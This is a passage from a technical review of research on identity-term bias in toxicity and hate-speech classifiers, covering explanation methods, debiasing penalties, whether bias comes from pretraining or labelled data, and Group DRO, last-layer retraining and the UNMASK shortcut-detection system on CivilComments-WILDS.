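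Balkır and colleagues give an example from a BERT classifier trained on the "hateful" label of the 2018 tweets. In "These women disgust me so much", "women" had a necessity of 0.99 and a sufficiency of 0.30, and "disgust" had a necessity of 0.96, so the prediction depended on both the group term and the hostile verb. When "Muslims" replaced "women", the group term had a necessity and a sufficiency of 1, and the necessity of "disgust" fell to 0.2, so the classifier would usually have flagged the sentence whatever the verb.

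The team then trained BERT on three datasets, using either a narrow hate label or a broader abuse label. They measured necessity and sufficiency on openly hateful sentences from HateCheck, and false alarms on its neutral and positive sentences about the same groups.

| Training data and label | "Women": necessity | Sufficiency | False alarms | "Muslims": necessity | Sufficiency | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
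| 2018 tweets, hate | 0.82 | 0.29 | 2% | 0.89 | 0.81 | 78% |
| 2018 tweets, abuse | 0.54 | 0.34 | 2% | 0.65 | 0.82 | 78% |
| 2017 tweets, hate | 0.58 | 0.21 | 2% | 0.91 | 0.74 | 78% |
| 2017 tweets, abuse | 0.82 | 0.43 | 31% | 0.83 | 0.41 | 22% |
| Reddit, hate | 0.96 | 0.71 | 36% | 0.97 | 0.88 | 82% |
| Reddit, abuse | 0.82 | 0.64 | 42% | 0.82 | 0.88 | 96% |

In five of six comparisons, the group term was less necessary under the abuse label than under the hate label, which makes sense because abuse doesn't have to target a social group. But a classifier can also rely too little on the target. The classifier trained on the abuse label in the 2018 tweets had the lowest necessity for both groups, and it flagged 37% of harmless complaints about objects, such as "I really can't stand cauliflower", compared with 5% for the version trained on hate.

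Sufficiency explains the false alarms much better than necessity does. Every classifier with a sufficiency above 0.7 for "Muslims" flagged at least 78% of the harmless sentences about Muslims. The team measured sufficiency only on hateful sentences, so its ability to predict errors on harmless ones is good evidence that it reflects how the classifiers work. However, the sample includes only six classifiers and two groups, and all the sentences come from similar templates.

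SHAP, a popular method that gives each word one score, missed some of these differences. It scored "Muslims" at 0.39 in the classifier trained on abuse in the 2018 tweets and 0.37 in the one trained on abuse in the 2017 tweets, although the classifiers' false alarm rates were 78% and 22%, respectively.

A common objection to occlusion is that a sentence with a blank in it is unlike anything in the training data, so its score may change because the sentence is strange and not because the word is missing. Balkır and colleagues therefore use a language model to fill the gaps. BERT would be a poor choice because it predicts the hidden word correctly about half the time, which would make predictable words look unimportant. They instead trained a version of GPT-2 on harmless texts so that its replacements would seldom be hateful. This only reduces the problem, because the replacements become less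 natural as the number of gaps grows.

### Concepts and linear probes

Some of what a classifier learns doesn't correspond to a single word. A researcher can test whether its internal vectors contain information about a property such as religion by training a linear probe, a simple separate classifier that predicts the property from the vectors.

A successful probe shows only that a model's vectors contain some information, not that the classifier uses it. Suppose a model represents each comment by two numbers, one for hostility and one that is 1 if the comment names Muslims and 0 otherwise. A probe can perfectly identify the comments that name Muslims, but if the classification layer gives the two numbers weights of 2 and 0, naming Muslims has no effect on the score. Researchers can test whether the classifier uses a property by erasing it from the vectors and checking whether predictions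 change, but erasing it may have unintended effects.

In *Towards Procedural Fairness*, Nejadgholi, Balkır and colleagues (2022) tested whether a classifier's score responds to a concept, in this case sentiment. They used Unitary's "unbiased" RoBERTa model, whose training had already reduced its bias on Civil Comments. They divided sentiment into five levels, from very negative to very positive. For each level, they put 100 adjectives into the sentence "They are ..." and recorded the model's final vector for each resulting sentence. They represented the concept as a direction, v, which is the average of 50 of these vectors.

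They then took 1,000 random tweets and calculated whether moving a tweet's vector h slightly in the direction v would raise the log-odds of toxicity, z:

slope = ∇z(h)·v

The concept's sensitivity score is the share of tweets with a positive slope. In the two-number example above, the slope along the direction for Muslims is 0, so the concept's sensitivity would correctly be 0. The team repeated the sensitivity calculation with 100 concept vectors, each the average of a different random selection.

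For sentences starting with "They are", the toxicity score had a sensitivity of 0.87 to very negative sentiment, 0.47 to negative sentiment, and 0 to the other three levels, which is sensible. When the sentences named Muslims, gay people or Black people, sensitivity stayed high even with very positive adjectives, so adding "Black people are wonderful" to a conversation would tend to raise its toxicity score. For women, the score still followed sentiment, as it should. For disabled people, it didn't respond even to very negative sentiment.

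Nejadgholi and colleagues conclude that group terms outweigh sentiment. The sensitivity score supports a slightly weaker claim, because it measures how often the toxicity score would rise, not by how much. A tiny increase on every tweet gives the maximum sensitivity of 1 but might never push a comment over a site's threshold. They also used only one sentence structure. But the results show that a model can do well on the AUC measures for nine groups and still treat praise for some of them as a sign of toxicity.

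### Training without a list of terms

Kennedy and colleagues' penalty covers only the terms on its list. Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022), in *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*, propose a penalty that needs no list. They start from the idea that a model overreacts to a word when the word's vector takes in too little of its context. They measure how widely token i spreads its attention by the entropy

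H_i = −Σ a_ij ln a_ij

where a_ij is the attention that token i pays to token j, averaged over the parallel sets of weights in a layer and then smoothed. In a text of four tokens, a token that pays equal attention to all of them has an entropy of 1.39, the maximum. One that gives 97% of its attention to itself and 1% to each of the others has an entropy of 1.28 after the smoothing. Training subtracts α times the average entropy of each layer from the loss, which rewards the model for using more of the sentence.

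The team tested this on English tweets labeled for misogyny and on tweets labeled for hate against many groups. They measured BPSN AUC on template sentences and F1 on ordinary test tweets.

| BERT version | F1, misogyny | BPSN AUC, misogyny | F1, many groups | BPSN AUC, many groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 69.6 | 0.67 | 64.7 | 0.67 |
| SOC penalty | 57.4 | 0.77 | 76.5 | 0.56 |
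| SOC penalty, "woman" and "women" not listed | 51.1 | 0.67 | – | – |
| Entropy penalty | 70.9 | 0.75 | 83.1 | 0.71 |

The SOC penalty depends on its word list. Without the two most relevant words, it no longer reduced false alarms (third row). On the misogyny data, the entropy penalty nearly matched the BPSN AUC of SOC with the full list, without lowering F1. Its F1 of 83.1 on the other dataset is only slightly above the score of about 82 that a model would get by calling every tweet hateful, because 88% of those tweets are hateful. On Italian tweets, BPSN AUC rose only from 0.48 to 0.49, which is no better than chance.

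Attanasio and colleagues also use attention entropy to find suspicious words. In a BERT model trained in the standard way on the misogyny tweets, the words with the lowest average entropy included "girls", "shut" and "trying", as well as several insults. This list is a useful starting point, but entropy only describes the model's attention, so finding out whether the model relies on "trying" requires changing the word and checking the score.

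Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, tried to teach BERT where to direct its attention. They used HateXplain, a set of 20,148 posts in which annotators marked the words that justified an offensive or hateful label. For posts with one of these labels, they added a second term to the loss:

loss = classification loss + α × (average squared difference between attention and the annotators' marks)

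The marks are 1 for chosen words and 0 for the rest. The attention comes from the [CLS] token at the start of the text, in one attention head of a single layer.

| | Standard BERT | With human rationales |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with annotators' words (F1) | 0.130 | 0.539 |
| Macro F1 for the labels | 0.674 | 0.682 |
| Subgroup AUC | 0.762 | 0.714 |
| BPSN AUC | 0.709 | 0.718 |
| BNSP AUC | 0.757 | 0.835 |

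The model's attention matched human judgment far better, but its false alarms barely changed. It became worse at separating toxic from harmless posts about the same group, and better at ranking attacks on a group above harmless posts that weren't about that group. One likely reason is that annotators often mark the group's name, as they did with "refugees" in a post that compared refugees to rabid foxes. The training also gave the model no guidance on harmless posts, where false alarms occur.

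When Eilertsen and colleagues raised α from 0 to 100, the attention's overlap with the annotators' words rose from 0.02 to 0.57, while subgroup AUC stayed between 0.71 and 0.72. If this attention had been driving the predictions, such a large change should have affected them more. The explanations became more plausible but not more faithful, as removing the highlighted words also lowered the model's confidence slightly less than it did for standard BERT.

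### Checking explanations against predictions

It remains unclear whether any of these methods can identify biased predictions. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, tested 16 variants of explanation methods on Civil Comments and a second Jigsaw dataset. For each comment, they measured how much the prediction changed when they swapped the named group for another, such as "Muslim" for "Christian". They then checked whether each method gave the group term more importance in comments where the swap had a larger effect.

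Occlusion was best at identifying BERT's biased predictions. Some gradient-based methods were best for Qwen3-4B, a language model prompted to classify the comments. The team split 4,000 of Qwen3-4B's predictions into two halves by how much importance one of these methods gave the group term. Swapping the group changed the predictions by an average of 5.02 percentage points in the top half and 0.09 in the bottom half. Asking a language model to identify the biased predictions worked much worse. Qwen3-4B labeled only 86 of its own 4,000 predictions as biased, and swapping the group changed those less than the others.

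These results answer part of the objection. A developer can use an importance score to find comments where the group's name matters, even if the score doesn't describe everything the model computes. Importance scores are less useful for choosing between models. Measuring the effect of swaps on a few hundred comments identified the fairest model more reliably than any explanation method did, and usually took less computing time.

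Wang and colleagues' experiments also support training with a penalty on the importance of group terms. This penalty narrowed differences between groups on several measures, most consistently in the share of toxic comments missed, usually with little loss of accuracy. The entropy penalty worked less well in their tests. For BERT on Civil Comments, it reduced the average effect of swapping racial groups from 3.17 to 2.95 percentage points but raised the effect of swapping religions from 1.27 to 1.58.

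A penalty on importance could hide a bias instead of removing it, because the model might learn to appear fair under the explanation method while its predictions stay the same. Wang and colleagues found that this risk depends on the method. After such training, attention became much worse at revealing the biased predictions that remained, especially when the penalty had used attention, but they could still be detected with occlusion.

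## Whether the bias comes from pretraining or from the labelled data

Importance scores can help a developer find that a classifier reacts to the word "Muslims", but they don't show whether it learned to do so in pretraining or from the labelled comments.

In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested the "bias transfer hypothesis" that stereotypes from pretraining pass into the fine-tuned classifier and cause harm there. The rival hypothesis is that the bias comes from the labelled comments, whatever model the developer starts with.

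Suppose a developer removes the stereotypes from the pretrained model and then fine-tunes it as usual. If the bias comes from pretraining, the classifier should wrongly flag fewer harmless comments about Muslims. If it comes from the labelled data, the model will relearn the same association during fine-tuning, and the classifier should flag about as many as before. The bias could also come partly from both sources, in which case cleaning up only one would leave much of it in place.

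### Stereotypes and errors on Gab

Social psychologists often describe stereotypes by how warm and how competent people think a group is. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (Davani, Atari and colleagues, 2021 preprint, later published in a journal) examined whether a classifier's errors follow these two dimensions. It used the Gab Hate Corpus, in which at least three of 18 trained annotators labelled each of 27,665 posts.

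To score a group, the team took the vector for its name from GloVe, a set of fixed word vectors built from Wikipedia, and compared it with 192 words for competence:

competence(group) = average of cos(group, w) over all words w in the list

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The warmth score is calculated the same way, with a list of 184 words. "Man" had the highest competence score, 0.22, and "elder" had the highest warmth score, 0.19.

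Annotators disagreed more about posts that mentioned groups with low scores. The team then fine-tuned BERT 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the posts, and tested it on the rest. For groups with low scores, the classifiers raised more false alarms and missed more hateful posts. A one-point rise in a group's competence score was associated with 20.3% fewer false alarms and 9.8% fewer missed hateful posts. For warmth, the figures were 8.4% and 3.6%.

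These effects may be much smaller than they look. If a point means a change of 1.0 in cosine similarity, a rise in competence from 0 to 0.22 would reduce false alarms by only about 5%. There is also less evidence than the count of 553,300 test predictions suggests, because each post appears in the test set about 20 times on average.

Davani and colleagues attribute part of the classifier's bias to annotators' stereotypes. In a separate survey, 857 American adults rated the warmth and competence of eight groups and labelled 56 Gab posts. They assigned 3% more hate labels to posts about a group for each extra point they gave it for competence on an eight-point scale. Warmth ratings made no significant difference. This is direct evidence that annotators' views affect labels, though the effect is small.

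The BERT experiment can't show whether the bias comes from pretraining or from the labelled data, because the team always started from the same pretrained model. The team measured stereotypes in GloVe, not in BERT, and the same stereotype could be present in Wikipedia, in BERT's pretraining text, in the Gab posts and in the annotators' judgments. Annotator disagreement can also produce apparent errors by itself, because the majority label is less reliable when annotators split two to one.

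### Bias scores and behaviour

*Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2020) tested whether lowering the bias measured inside a model makes its applications fairer, as many researchers assume. It measured this internal bias with the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which compares each word's average similarity to two lists, such as family words and career words. If "woman" has an average similarity of 0.5 to the family words and 0.3 to the career words, its score is 0.2. WEAT then compares the scores of female and male words.

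The team trained hundreds of models on word vectors whose bias they had deliberately reduced or increased. For English hate speech, they trained convolutional networks on the 2018 tweets and labelled 10,000 test tweets by whether each targeted men, women or neither. They compared WEAT scores with the differences between groups in precision (the share of flagged tweets that are hateful) and recall (the share of hateful tweets that the classifier flags). Across hate speech detection and a second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, the correlation was moderately high in a few conditions but absent or negative in most.

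The networks could not change the word vectors during training, so any bias in the vectors had a good chance of affecting the results. However, a poor correlation could mean that WEAT measures the wrong thing, since associations between women and family may have little to do with insults against women. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) addressed this by taking WEAT's words from the application tests. The correlation became moderate to high for pronouns but remained close to zero for hate speech.

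These experiments used fixed word vectors, but bias scores for newer language models have similar problems. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) fine-tuned five language models to predict people's occupations and found that some internal measures of bias correlated strongly with bias in the predictions, and others less strongly. In *Choose Your Lenses* (2022), a strong correlation disappeared when the researchers calculated the internal score on a different dataset (r² = 0.025). A developer therefore can't infer from a pretrained model's low bias score that a toxicity classifier built from it will be fair. To find out whether bias transfers, researchers have to change the pretrained model and measure the classifier's errors.

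### Removing pretraining, labelled examples or both

Steed and colleagues measured bias in RoBERTa before and after fine-tuning it on the Wikipedia comments that Dixon and colleagues had used. For each of 50 identity terms, they had the pretrained model complete sentences about a person from that group and measured how negative its 20 most likely words were. After fine-tuning, they compared the false positive rate for each term with the overall rate.

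They then repeated the fine-tuning with random weights instead of pretrained ones, and without the training comments that mention identity terms. The table shows how strongly the bias across the 50 terms correlated with the bias in the ordinary classifier. A correlation near 1 means that largely the same terms triggered the most false alarms.

| | Comments with identity terms kept | Comments with identity terms removed |
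|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 1 (ordinary classifier) | 0.93 |
| Not pretrained | 0.64 | 0.09 |

Removing either pretraining or the labelled mentions of a group left much of the pattern of bias in place, and only removing both eliminated it. After pretraining, RoBERTa treated "gay" as a sign of toxicity even without labelled comments about gay people. Steed and colleagues suggest that it had learned from web text how often people use the word as an insult. Without pretraining, a small number of labelled mentions was enough to produce the bias.

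The classifier without pretraining provides weak evidence, because its accuracy was only 67.4%, compared with 94.3% for the ordinary one. Only about one in ten of these Wikipedia comments is toxic, so calling every comment harmless would score about 90%. The team ran a better test by adding uniform random noise to the pretrained word vectors. The resulting classifier's accuracy was 93.1%, and its bias correlated with the ordinary classifier's at 0.91 after fine-tuning, compared with only 0.56 before. Noise and random weights modestly reduced the median bias, but did not reduce the largest biases, such as the one against "gay".

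### How much each source explains

Steed and colleagues also used regression to estimate how much the pretrained model and the fine-tuning data each contribute to the differences in false alarms between terms. In the ordinary classifier, the pretrained model's negative sentiment explained 7.3% of the variation. Adding the share of each term's labelled mentions that were toxic raised this to about 29%. They concluded that the fine-tuning data contributes much more than the pretrained model.

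For toxicity, their own figures support a weaker conclusion. If the labelled data explained the link between sentiment and false alarms, the coefficient for sentiment should shrink once the regression includes the toxic share. It stayed at 0.57. (In their second task, predicting occupations from online biographies, the coefficient did change, from slightly positive to slightly negative.)

The two effects are also similar in size. According to the coefficients for the ordinary classifier, false positives are 5.9% higher when negative sentiment rises by 0.1 (one standard deviation) and 6.5% higher when the toxic share rises by ten percentage points. The paper's main comparison, 3.7% against 6.3%, also includes models with added noise or altered training data.

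The 7.3% is probably too low as well, because it comes from noisy measurements of individual sentence templates. When measured by term, the correlation between sentiment and false alarms was 0.59, which would correspond to about 35% of the variation. But a second measure of the pretrained model's bias gave more support to Steed and colleagues' view. Its coefficient fell from 0.40 to 0.29 and was no longer statistically significant when they added the toxic share.

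### Three sources of bias compared

Steed and colleagues' method for removing specific stereotypes was SentDebias. It estimates a direction v in the model's vectors along which, for example, sentences about men and women differ. It then removes that part of each vector h:

new h = h − γ(h·v)v

With γ = 1, h = (3, 1) and v = (1, 0), the new vector is (0, 1). SentDebias reduced RoBERTa's association between pronouns and occupations, but after fine-tuning the model was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon from a biography that used "he" as from one that used "she". The reported test covered only occupations.

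Elsafoury and Katsigiannis (2023), in *On Bias and Fairness in NLP*, applied SentDebias to toxicity detection. They fine-tuned ALBERT, BERT and RoBERTa on Civil Comments and compared three sources of bias:

- Representation bias is the stereotypes in the pretrained model.
- Selection bias is a difference between groups in the share of labelled comments that are toxic.
- Overamplification bias arises when training exaggerates small differences in how groups appear in the data. The researchers measured it by the difference in the number of comments about each group.

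They first calculated how strongly each source of bias correlated with unfairness. In ALBERT, the correlation with the gap in false positive rates was 0.988 for overamplification, 0.984 for selection and 0.466 for representation. These figures can't establish a ranking, because each is based on only three data points, one each for gender, race and religion. With three points, even a correlation of 0.988 has a p-value of about 0.10. In RoBERTa, representation bias had the highest correlation with two of the three fairness measures.

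The removal experiments are more useful. The researchers compared groups, such as Muslims with Christians, by the gaps in their false positive rates, true positive rates and AUCs. Three models and three attributes gave nine cases. The table counts the cases in which all three gaps narrowed:

| Change | Cases with all gaps narrower | AUC for toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.83–0.85 |
| SentDebias before fine-tuning | 1 of 9 | 0.83–0.86 |
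| Extra toxic examples to equalise the groups' toxic shares | 2 of 9 | 0.82–0.84 |
| Copies of comments with group names swapped | 6 of 9 | 0.84–0.87 |
| Both changes to the data | 5 of 9 | 0.80–0.83 |
| SentDebias before fine-tuning and both changes to the data | 5 of 9 | 0.79–0.84 |
| SentDebias after fine-tuning | 5 of 9 | 0.42–0.56 |

Small gaps alone can mislead, as the last row shows. SentDebias damaged the fine-tuned models so badly that most of them flagged either almost everything or almost nothing, which keeps the gaps small because every group is treated alike. Swapping group names was the best method. For example, a comment about Muslims also appeared in versions about Christians and Jews with the same label. This narrowed most gaps and slightly improved the AUC.

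Elsafoury and Katsigiannis describe this as removing overamplification bias, which they conclude is the most influential source. But swapping names also equalised the groups' toxic shares, so the experiment changed two sources at once. They had also built the test set with the same kind of swaps, which probably favoured this method. Many gaps were tiny to begin with. In the one case where applying SentDebias before fine-tuning narrowed all three gaps, the gap in false positive rates fell only from 0.022 to 0.021. Baldini and colleagues found that fairness varied a lot between training runs, so differences this small could be due to chance.

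A classifier can also treat groups equally and still raise false alarms about all of them. After the swaps, 20% of the comments about each racial group were toxic, compared with 8% of the whole Civil Comments dataset. A classifier could still learn to treat any mention of race as a sign of toxicity, and comparing racial groups with each other would not reveal this.

### Why deleting examples may fail

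Elsafoury and Katsigiannis reduced bias by changing the training data, and they see this as conflicting with Steed and colleagues' finding that changing the data did little for a pretrained model. But Steed and colleagues removed comments about the groups, while Elsafoury and Katsigiannis added comments that put different groups in the same contexts.

Research on other shortcuts offers a possible explanation. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) studied natural language inference and paraphrase detection. They found that pretrained models resist shortcuts better because they generalise from the few training examples that contradict those shortcuts. MultiNLI, for example, has 261 examples that contradict the word-overlap rule. When such examples were scarce, pretrained models did as poorly as models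 trained from scratch.

In toxicity detection, the contradicting examples are harmless comments that mention a group. Deleting every comment containing "gay" removes both the toxic examples that teach the shortcut and the harmless ones that could correct an association learned in pretraining. This would explain why Steed and colleagues' deletions failed, although Tu and colleagues did not test toxicity classifiers. The same reasoning suggests that pretraining can make a classifier easier to correct if the labelled data contains enough harmless mentions.

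Ramponi and Tonelli roughly halved BERT's false positives by masking only the identity terms and keeping the rest of each comment in the training data. This result is hard to compare directly with Steed and colleagues' correlation of 0.93, which shows that the same terms still fared worst but doesn't show that each had as many false positives as before.

There is also some evidence that changes made before the final fine-tuning can last. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) fine-tuned a language model on one or more tasks with a penalty for bias, then replaced its classification layer and fine-tuned it on another task without the penalty. According to Steed and colleagues, the first fine-tuning can reduce bias in the later task. SentDebias may therefore have failed more because of the method itself than because the starting model has little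 influence. Subtracting one direction from the vectors may leave the same information elsewhere in them, where fine-tuning can still use it.

There is therefore little reason to blame only the labelled data. The studies agree that lowering a pretrained model's bias score does not reliably make a toxicity classifier fairer, but this does not show that the model contributes no bias. Ravuru and Srivastava found that BERT and RoBERTa learned different shortcuts from the same inference examples, which also suggests that the choice of pretrained model matters. For a developer with a limited budget, adding harmless comments about the affected groups to the labelled data is still a better first step than debiasing the pretrained model, because it can counteract an association from either source.

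### Larger models

All of these toxicity experiments used small models. Steed and colleagues tested a version of RoBERTa with 125 million parameters, while many current language models have billions. Size alone may not change the result much, since Baldini and colleagues found that size explained little of the difference in fairness between fine-tuned models. But they did not vary the pretrained model's stereotypes separately from its size.

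How a developer uses a larger model probably matters more. Many developers describe the task in a prompt, without fine-tuning the model on labelled comments. This rules out fine-tuning data, the source proposed by the second hypothesis, so any bias must come from the model's earlier training or from the prompt. Wang and colleagues prompted Qwen3-4B without fine-tuning it and found that swapping the named group changed its predictions by about 2.6 percentage points on average. The model's earlier training may have included human-labelled examples as well as web text, so the result doesn't show that pretraining alone was responsible.

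*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) notes in its literature review that an internal bias score can change while the model's behaviour stays the same. A developer who fine-tunes a prompted model can run Wang and colleagues' swap test before and after to see whether the labelled data reduced or increased the bias. The question of where bias comes from also arises for reward models, which can inherit values from the language models they are built from.

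## Proving a shortcut and training it away on CivilComments-WILDS

A developer who cannot collect more harmless comments can still change how the classifier learns from the existing ones. Researchers often compare such methods on CivilComments-WILDS, a version of Civil Comments with fixed training and test sets. It is one of ten datasets in *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark for models whose test data differ from their training data.

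The training set has about 269,000 comments, and the test comments come from different articles. Labels record whether a comment mentions any of eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. They describe what a comment is about, not who wrote it. For example, "What do Black and LGBT people have to do with bicycle licensing?" is labeled as a harmless comment that mentions two of these identities, Black and LGBTQ.

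### Worst-group accuracy

Eight identities and two labels make 16 groups, such as harmless comments that mention Muslims. The groups overlap, because a comment can mention several identities. The benchmark's main measure is the accuracy on whichever group the classifier handles worst:

worst-group accuracy = min over identities a and labels y of P(correct | a, y)

For a harmless group, this is the share of comments the classifier leaves alone. For a toxic group, it is the share it catches.

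Average accuracy hides failures on small groups. A classifier that never flagged anything would score well on average, because most comments are harmless, but its worst-group accuracy would be zero. In *WILDS*, DistilBERT with standard training had an average accuracy of 92.2% but a worst-group accuracy of 56.0%.

The second figure doesn't show which mistake the classifier makes. It could be flagging 44% of the harmless comments about a group or missing 44% of the toxic ones. When Ravuru and Srivastava fine-tuned BERT on the benchmark in the standard way, the worst group was toxic comments about Christians, so the low score came from missed abuse. A method can improve such a score just by flagging more comments. The measure is also noisy. Its standard deviation across training runs was 3.6 points for DistilBERT, compared with 0.1 for average accuracy.

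### Group DRO

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, proposed training directly for the worst group. Their method, group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), looks for the model weights θ that make the highest group loss as low as possible:

minimise over θ: max over groups g of L_g(θ)

Here L_g is the average loss on group g. Training only on the worst group at each step can be unstable, so the algorithm gives every group a weight q_g and updates it gradually:

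q_g ← q_g × e^(ηL_g), then divide all the weights by their sum

η sets how fast the group weights change. The algorithm multiplies each comment's effect on the model by the weight of its group. Suppose two groups start with weights of 0.5 and have losses of 0.2 and 1.2, and η is 0.1. After one update, the second group's weight is 0.525. After ten updates at the same losses, it is 0.73, so the model learns mostly from that group until its loss falls.

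Ordinary reweighting is a simpler method that gives each group a fixed weight, usually to compensate for differences in group size, regardless of how well the model performs on that group. Sagawa and colleagues proved that, for simple models with a convex loss, some set of fixed weights gives the same solution as Group DRO. Such weights may not exist for neural networks.

They tested both methods on MultiNLI, grouping examples by label and by whether the hypothesis contains a negation. The smallest group, entailments with a negation, had 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples. Fixed weights gave BERT a worst-group accuracy of 64.8%, slightly lower than with standard training, while Group DRO reached 77.7%.

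That result required stopping training early. When the team trained BERT until it fitted nearly all the training examples, Group DRO reached only 66.4%, against 65.7% for standard training. By then BERT had memorized the rare examples without learning a rule that worked on new ones, and the loss was close to zero for every group, so Group DRO had no worst group to concentrate on.

On CivilComments-WILDS, Group DRO raised DistilBERT's worst-group accuracy from 56.0% to 70.0%. It beat standard training on none of the other nine WILDS datasets. Two methods designed for other kinds of change between training and test data reached 65.6% and 66.3%, and *WILDS* attributes their gains to showing the model under-represented comments more often. Some of Group DRO's gain may have the same cause.

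### Retraining the last layer

Deep feature reweighting (DFR), a method from Kirichenko and colleagues, changes much less of the model. The developer fine-tunes BERT as usual, freezes everything except the classification layer, and retrains that layer from scratch on a small sample with equal numbers of comments from every group. The method assumes that BERT's vectors already contain the information needed to recognise toxicity, and that only the classification layer gives the group's name too much weight.

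In the worked example with 10,000 comments, the smallest of the four cells held the 90 toxic comments naming the group, so a balanced sample has 90 comments from each cell, or 360 in total. The odds of toxicity are then 1 whether or not a comment names the group, so the weight for the group's name falls from 1.69 to ln(1/1) = 0.

The constant b also changes, from −2.54 to 0. The new layer was trained on a sample in which half the comments are toxic, while the true share was 8%. It will therefore flag ambiguous comments more readily, whichever group they mention. This effect is separate from removing the shortcut, and it catches more abuse but causes more false alarms.

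Group DRO and DFR both need a group label for each training comment. Crowd workers supplied those labels for Civil Comments, but most datasets have none.

### UNMASK, step by step

Ravuru and Srivastava designed their system, UNMASK, to find the groups without human labels and to check that a classifier uses the patterns that define them. On CivilComments-WILDS it works as follows:

1. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, reads small batches from a sample of 5,000 training comments without their labels. It proposes superficial patterns and writes each as a line of Python code that returns true or false for any comment, such as a check for words from a list.
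2. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the code matches its description, and GPT-4o rewrites faulty code. Removing duplicates and rules that still fail leaves 223 of the 1,695 proposals.
3. The system runs every rule on the sample and keeps those linked to a label, with an odds ratio of at least 1.5 and a significant result after correction for the many tests. The link must hold again in the 30% of comments set aside for this purpose. The ten best rules go forward.
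4. A screening test looks at harmless comments only. A rule passes if the classifier calls them toxic more often when the pattern is present.
5. GPT-4o edits comments so that the rule returns false but the toxicity label stays the same. The code confirms that the pattern has gone, and Qwen3-32B judges the label.
6. The system compares the classifier's toxicity score before and after each edit:

Δp = score after the edit − score before it

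It counts the classifier as relying on the pattern if the score falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and the fall is statistically significant.

All ten patterns passed for both BERT and RoBERTa. The table shows the average change in the toxicity score, in percentage points:

| Pattern | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Religious keywords | −43.0 | −42.6 |
| Racial or ethnic identifiers | −48.5 | −47.8 |
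| Ethnic, religious or racial group names | −52.1 | −51.0 |
| Mentions of race or ethnicity | −46.3 | −45.2 |
| Social issues such as racism and sexism | −48.3 | −48.4 |
| Words about racism or supremacy | −49.5 | −49.2 |
| Sexual orientation terms | −49.4 | −47.6 |
| Frequent use of "you" | −39.7 | −40.1 |
| Interjections | −24.3 | −28.4 |
| Insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" | −66.8 | −65.6 |

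Six of the rules contain words for the benchmark's identities. Together they cover every identity except male and female, although GPT-4o was not given the benchmark's list of identities.

### What the drops measure

These changes are far above the 3-point threshold, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. But they overstate the effect of each pattern, because GPT-4o removed all the patterns it found in a comment at once. If a comment called Muslims idiots, one edit could remove both the group's name and the insult, and the whole drop would count towards both rules. Four of the rules also concern race and overlap heavily, which may explain why their results are so similar.

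Ravuru and Srivastava say that the drops are upper limits. In a stricter test, they removed one pattern while keeping the others. Nine of the ten patterns still had a significant effect on BERT, the exception being interjections (p = 0.068). So it is fairly safe to conclude that BERT relies on most of the patterns, but not that naming a group adds 50 points to a comment's score.

An edit can also change more than the pattern. Replacing the target of an attack with a vaguer word may make the comment milder, in which case a lower score is correct. A human reviewer checked 50 edited Civil Comments, five for each pattern, and agreed that 49 had kept their label. Frequent label changes are therefore unlikely, though with one reviewer and 50 comments the true error rate could be around 10%. The check also can't detect smaller changes in severity, because the only labels are toxic and harmless.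 A vicious comment could become mildly rude and still be labeled toxic.

The size of the drops also suggests that the team mostly edited comments that BERT already scored as toxic. An average score can fall by 52 points only if it starts at 0.52 or higher, and harmless comments about white people averaged just 0.21 in Surana's experiment with DistilBERT.

The drops are therefore evidence about what Balkır and colleagues call necessity, since BERT often stops recognising a toxic comment once the group's name is removed. In their experiments, sufficiency predicted false alarms much better than necessity. The screening test in step 4 is more relevant to false alarms because it uses only harmless comments, and all ten patterns passed it. But it doesn't show that the pattern is the cause, because harmless comments that name a group may also contain more angry language than other harmless comments.

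### What makes a feature spurious for toxicity

Insults had the largest effect of any pattern, but they count as spurious only because UNMASK's definition is so broad. GPT-4o was instructed to avoid patterns that matter to the task, but it proposed insults anyway, and no later step removed them.

In an experiment on film reviews, words such as "excellent" and "terrible" passed the statistical filter with high odds ratios. When GPT-4o removed them but kept the opinion the same, BERT's predictions changed by less than one point on average, and UNMASK reported no shortcuts. Ravuru and Srivastava had expected this, because such words correlate with the label by expressing the sentiment that the task measures. The result seems at first to show that UNMASK can distinguish these words from shortcuts.

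The same reasoning applies to "idiot" in a toxicity dataset, but UNMASK reported its largest effect there. A more likely explanation is that a film review repeats its opinion in many ways, so BERT can still recognise it after the edit, while a comment may contain only one insult. The test can show that a classifier relies on a feature, but deciding whether it should requires a judgement about toxicity, as Eisenstein argued about spurious correlations more generally.

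The differences between forums that Adragna and colleagues describe suggest defining a feature as spurious if its link to toxicity is unstable, a criterion that needs less judgement. They tested a training method based on this idea, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which penalises a model when the best way of using its features differs between training sets.

IRM reduced the model's reliance on identity. For comments about Black people, it raised accuracy on the reversed test set by about ten points, to 58.1%, and lowered accuracy on comments like the training data by about five points. But the team found that the model was using comment length. Length was consistently linked to toxicity across the training sets but doesn't make a comment toxic, so a stable link is not enough to make a feature legitimate.

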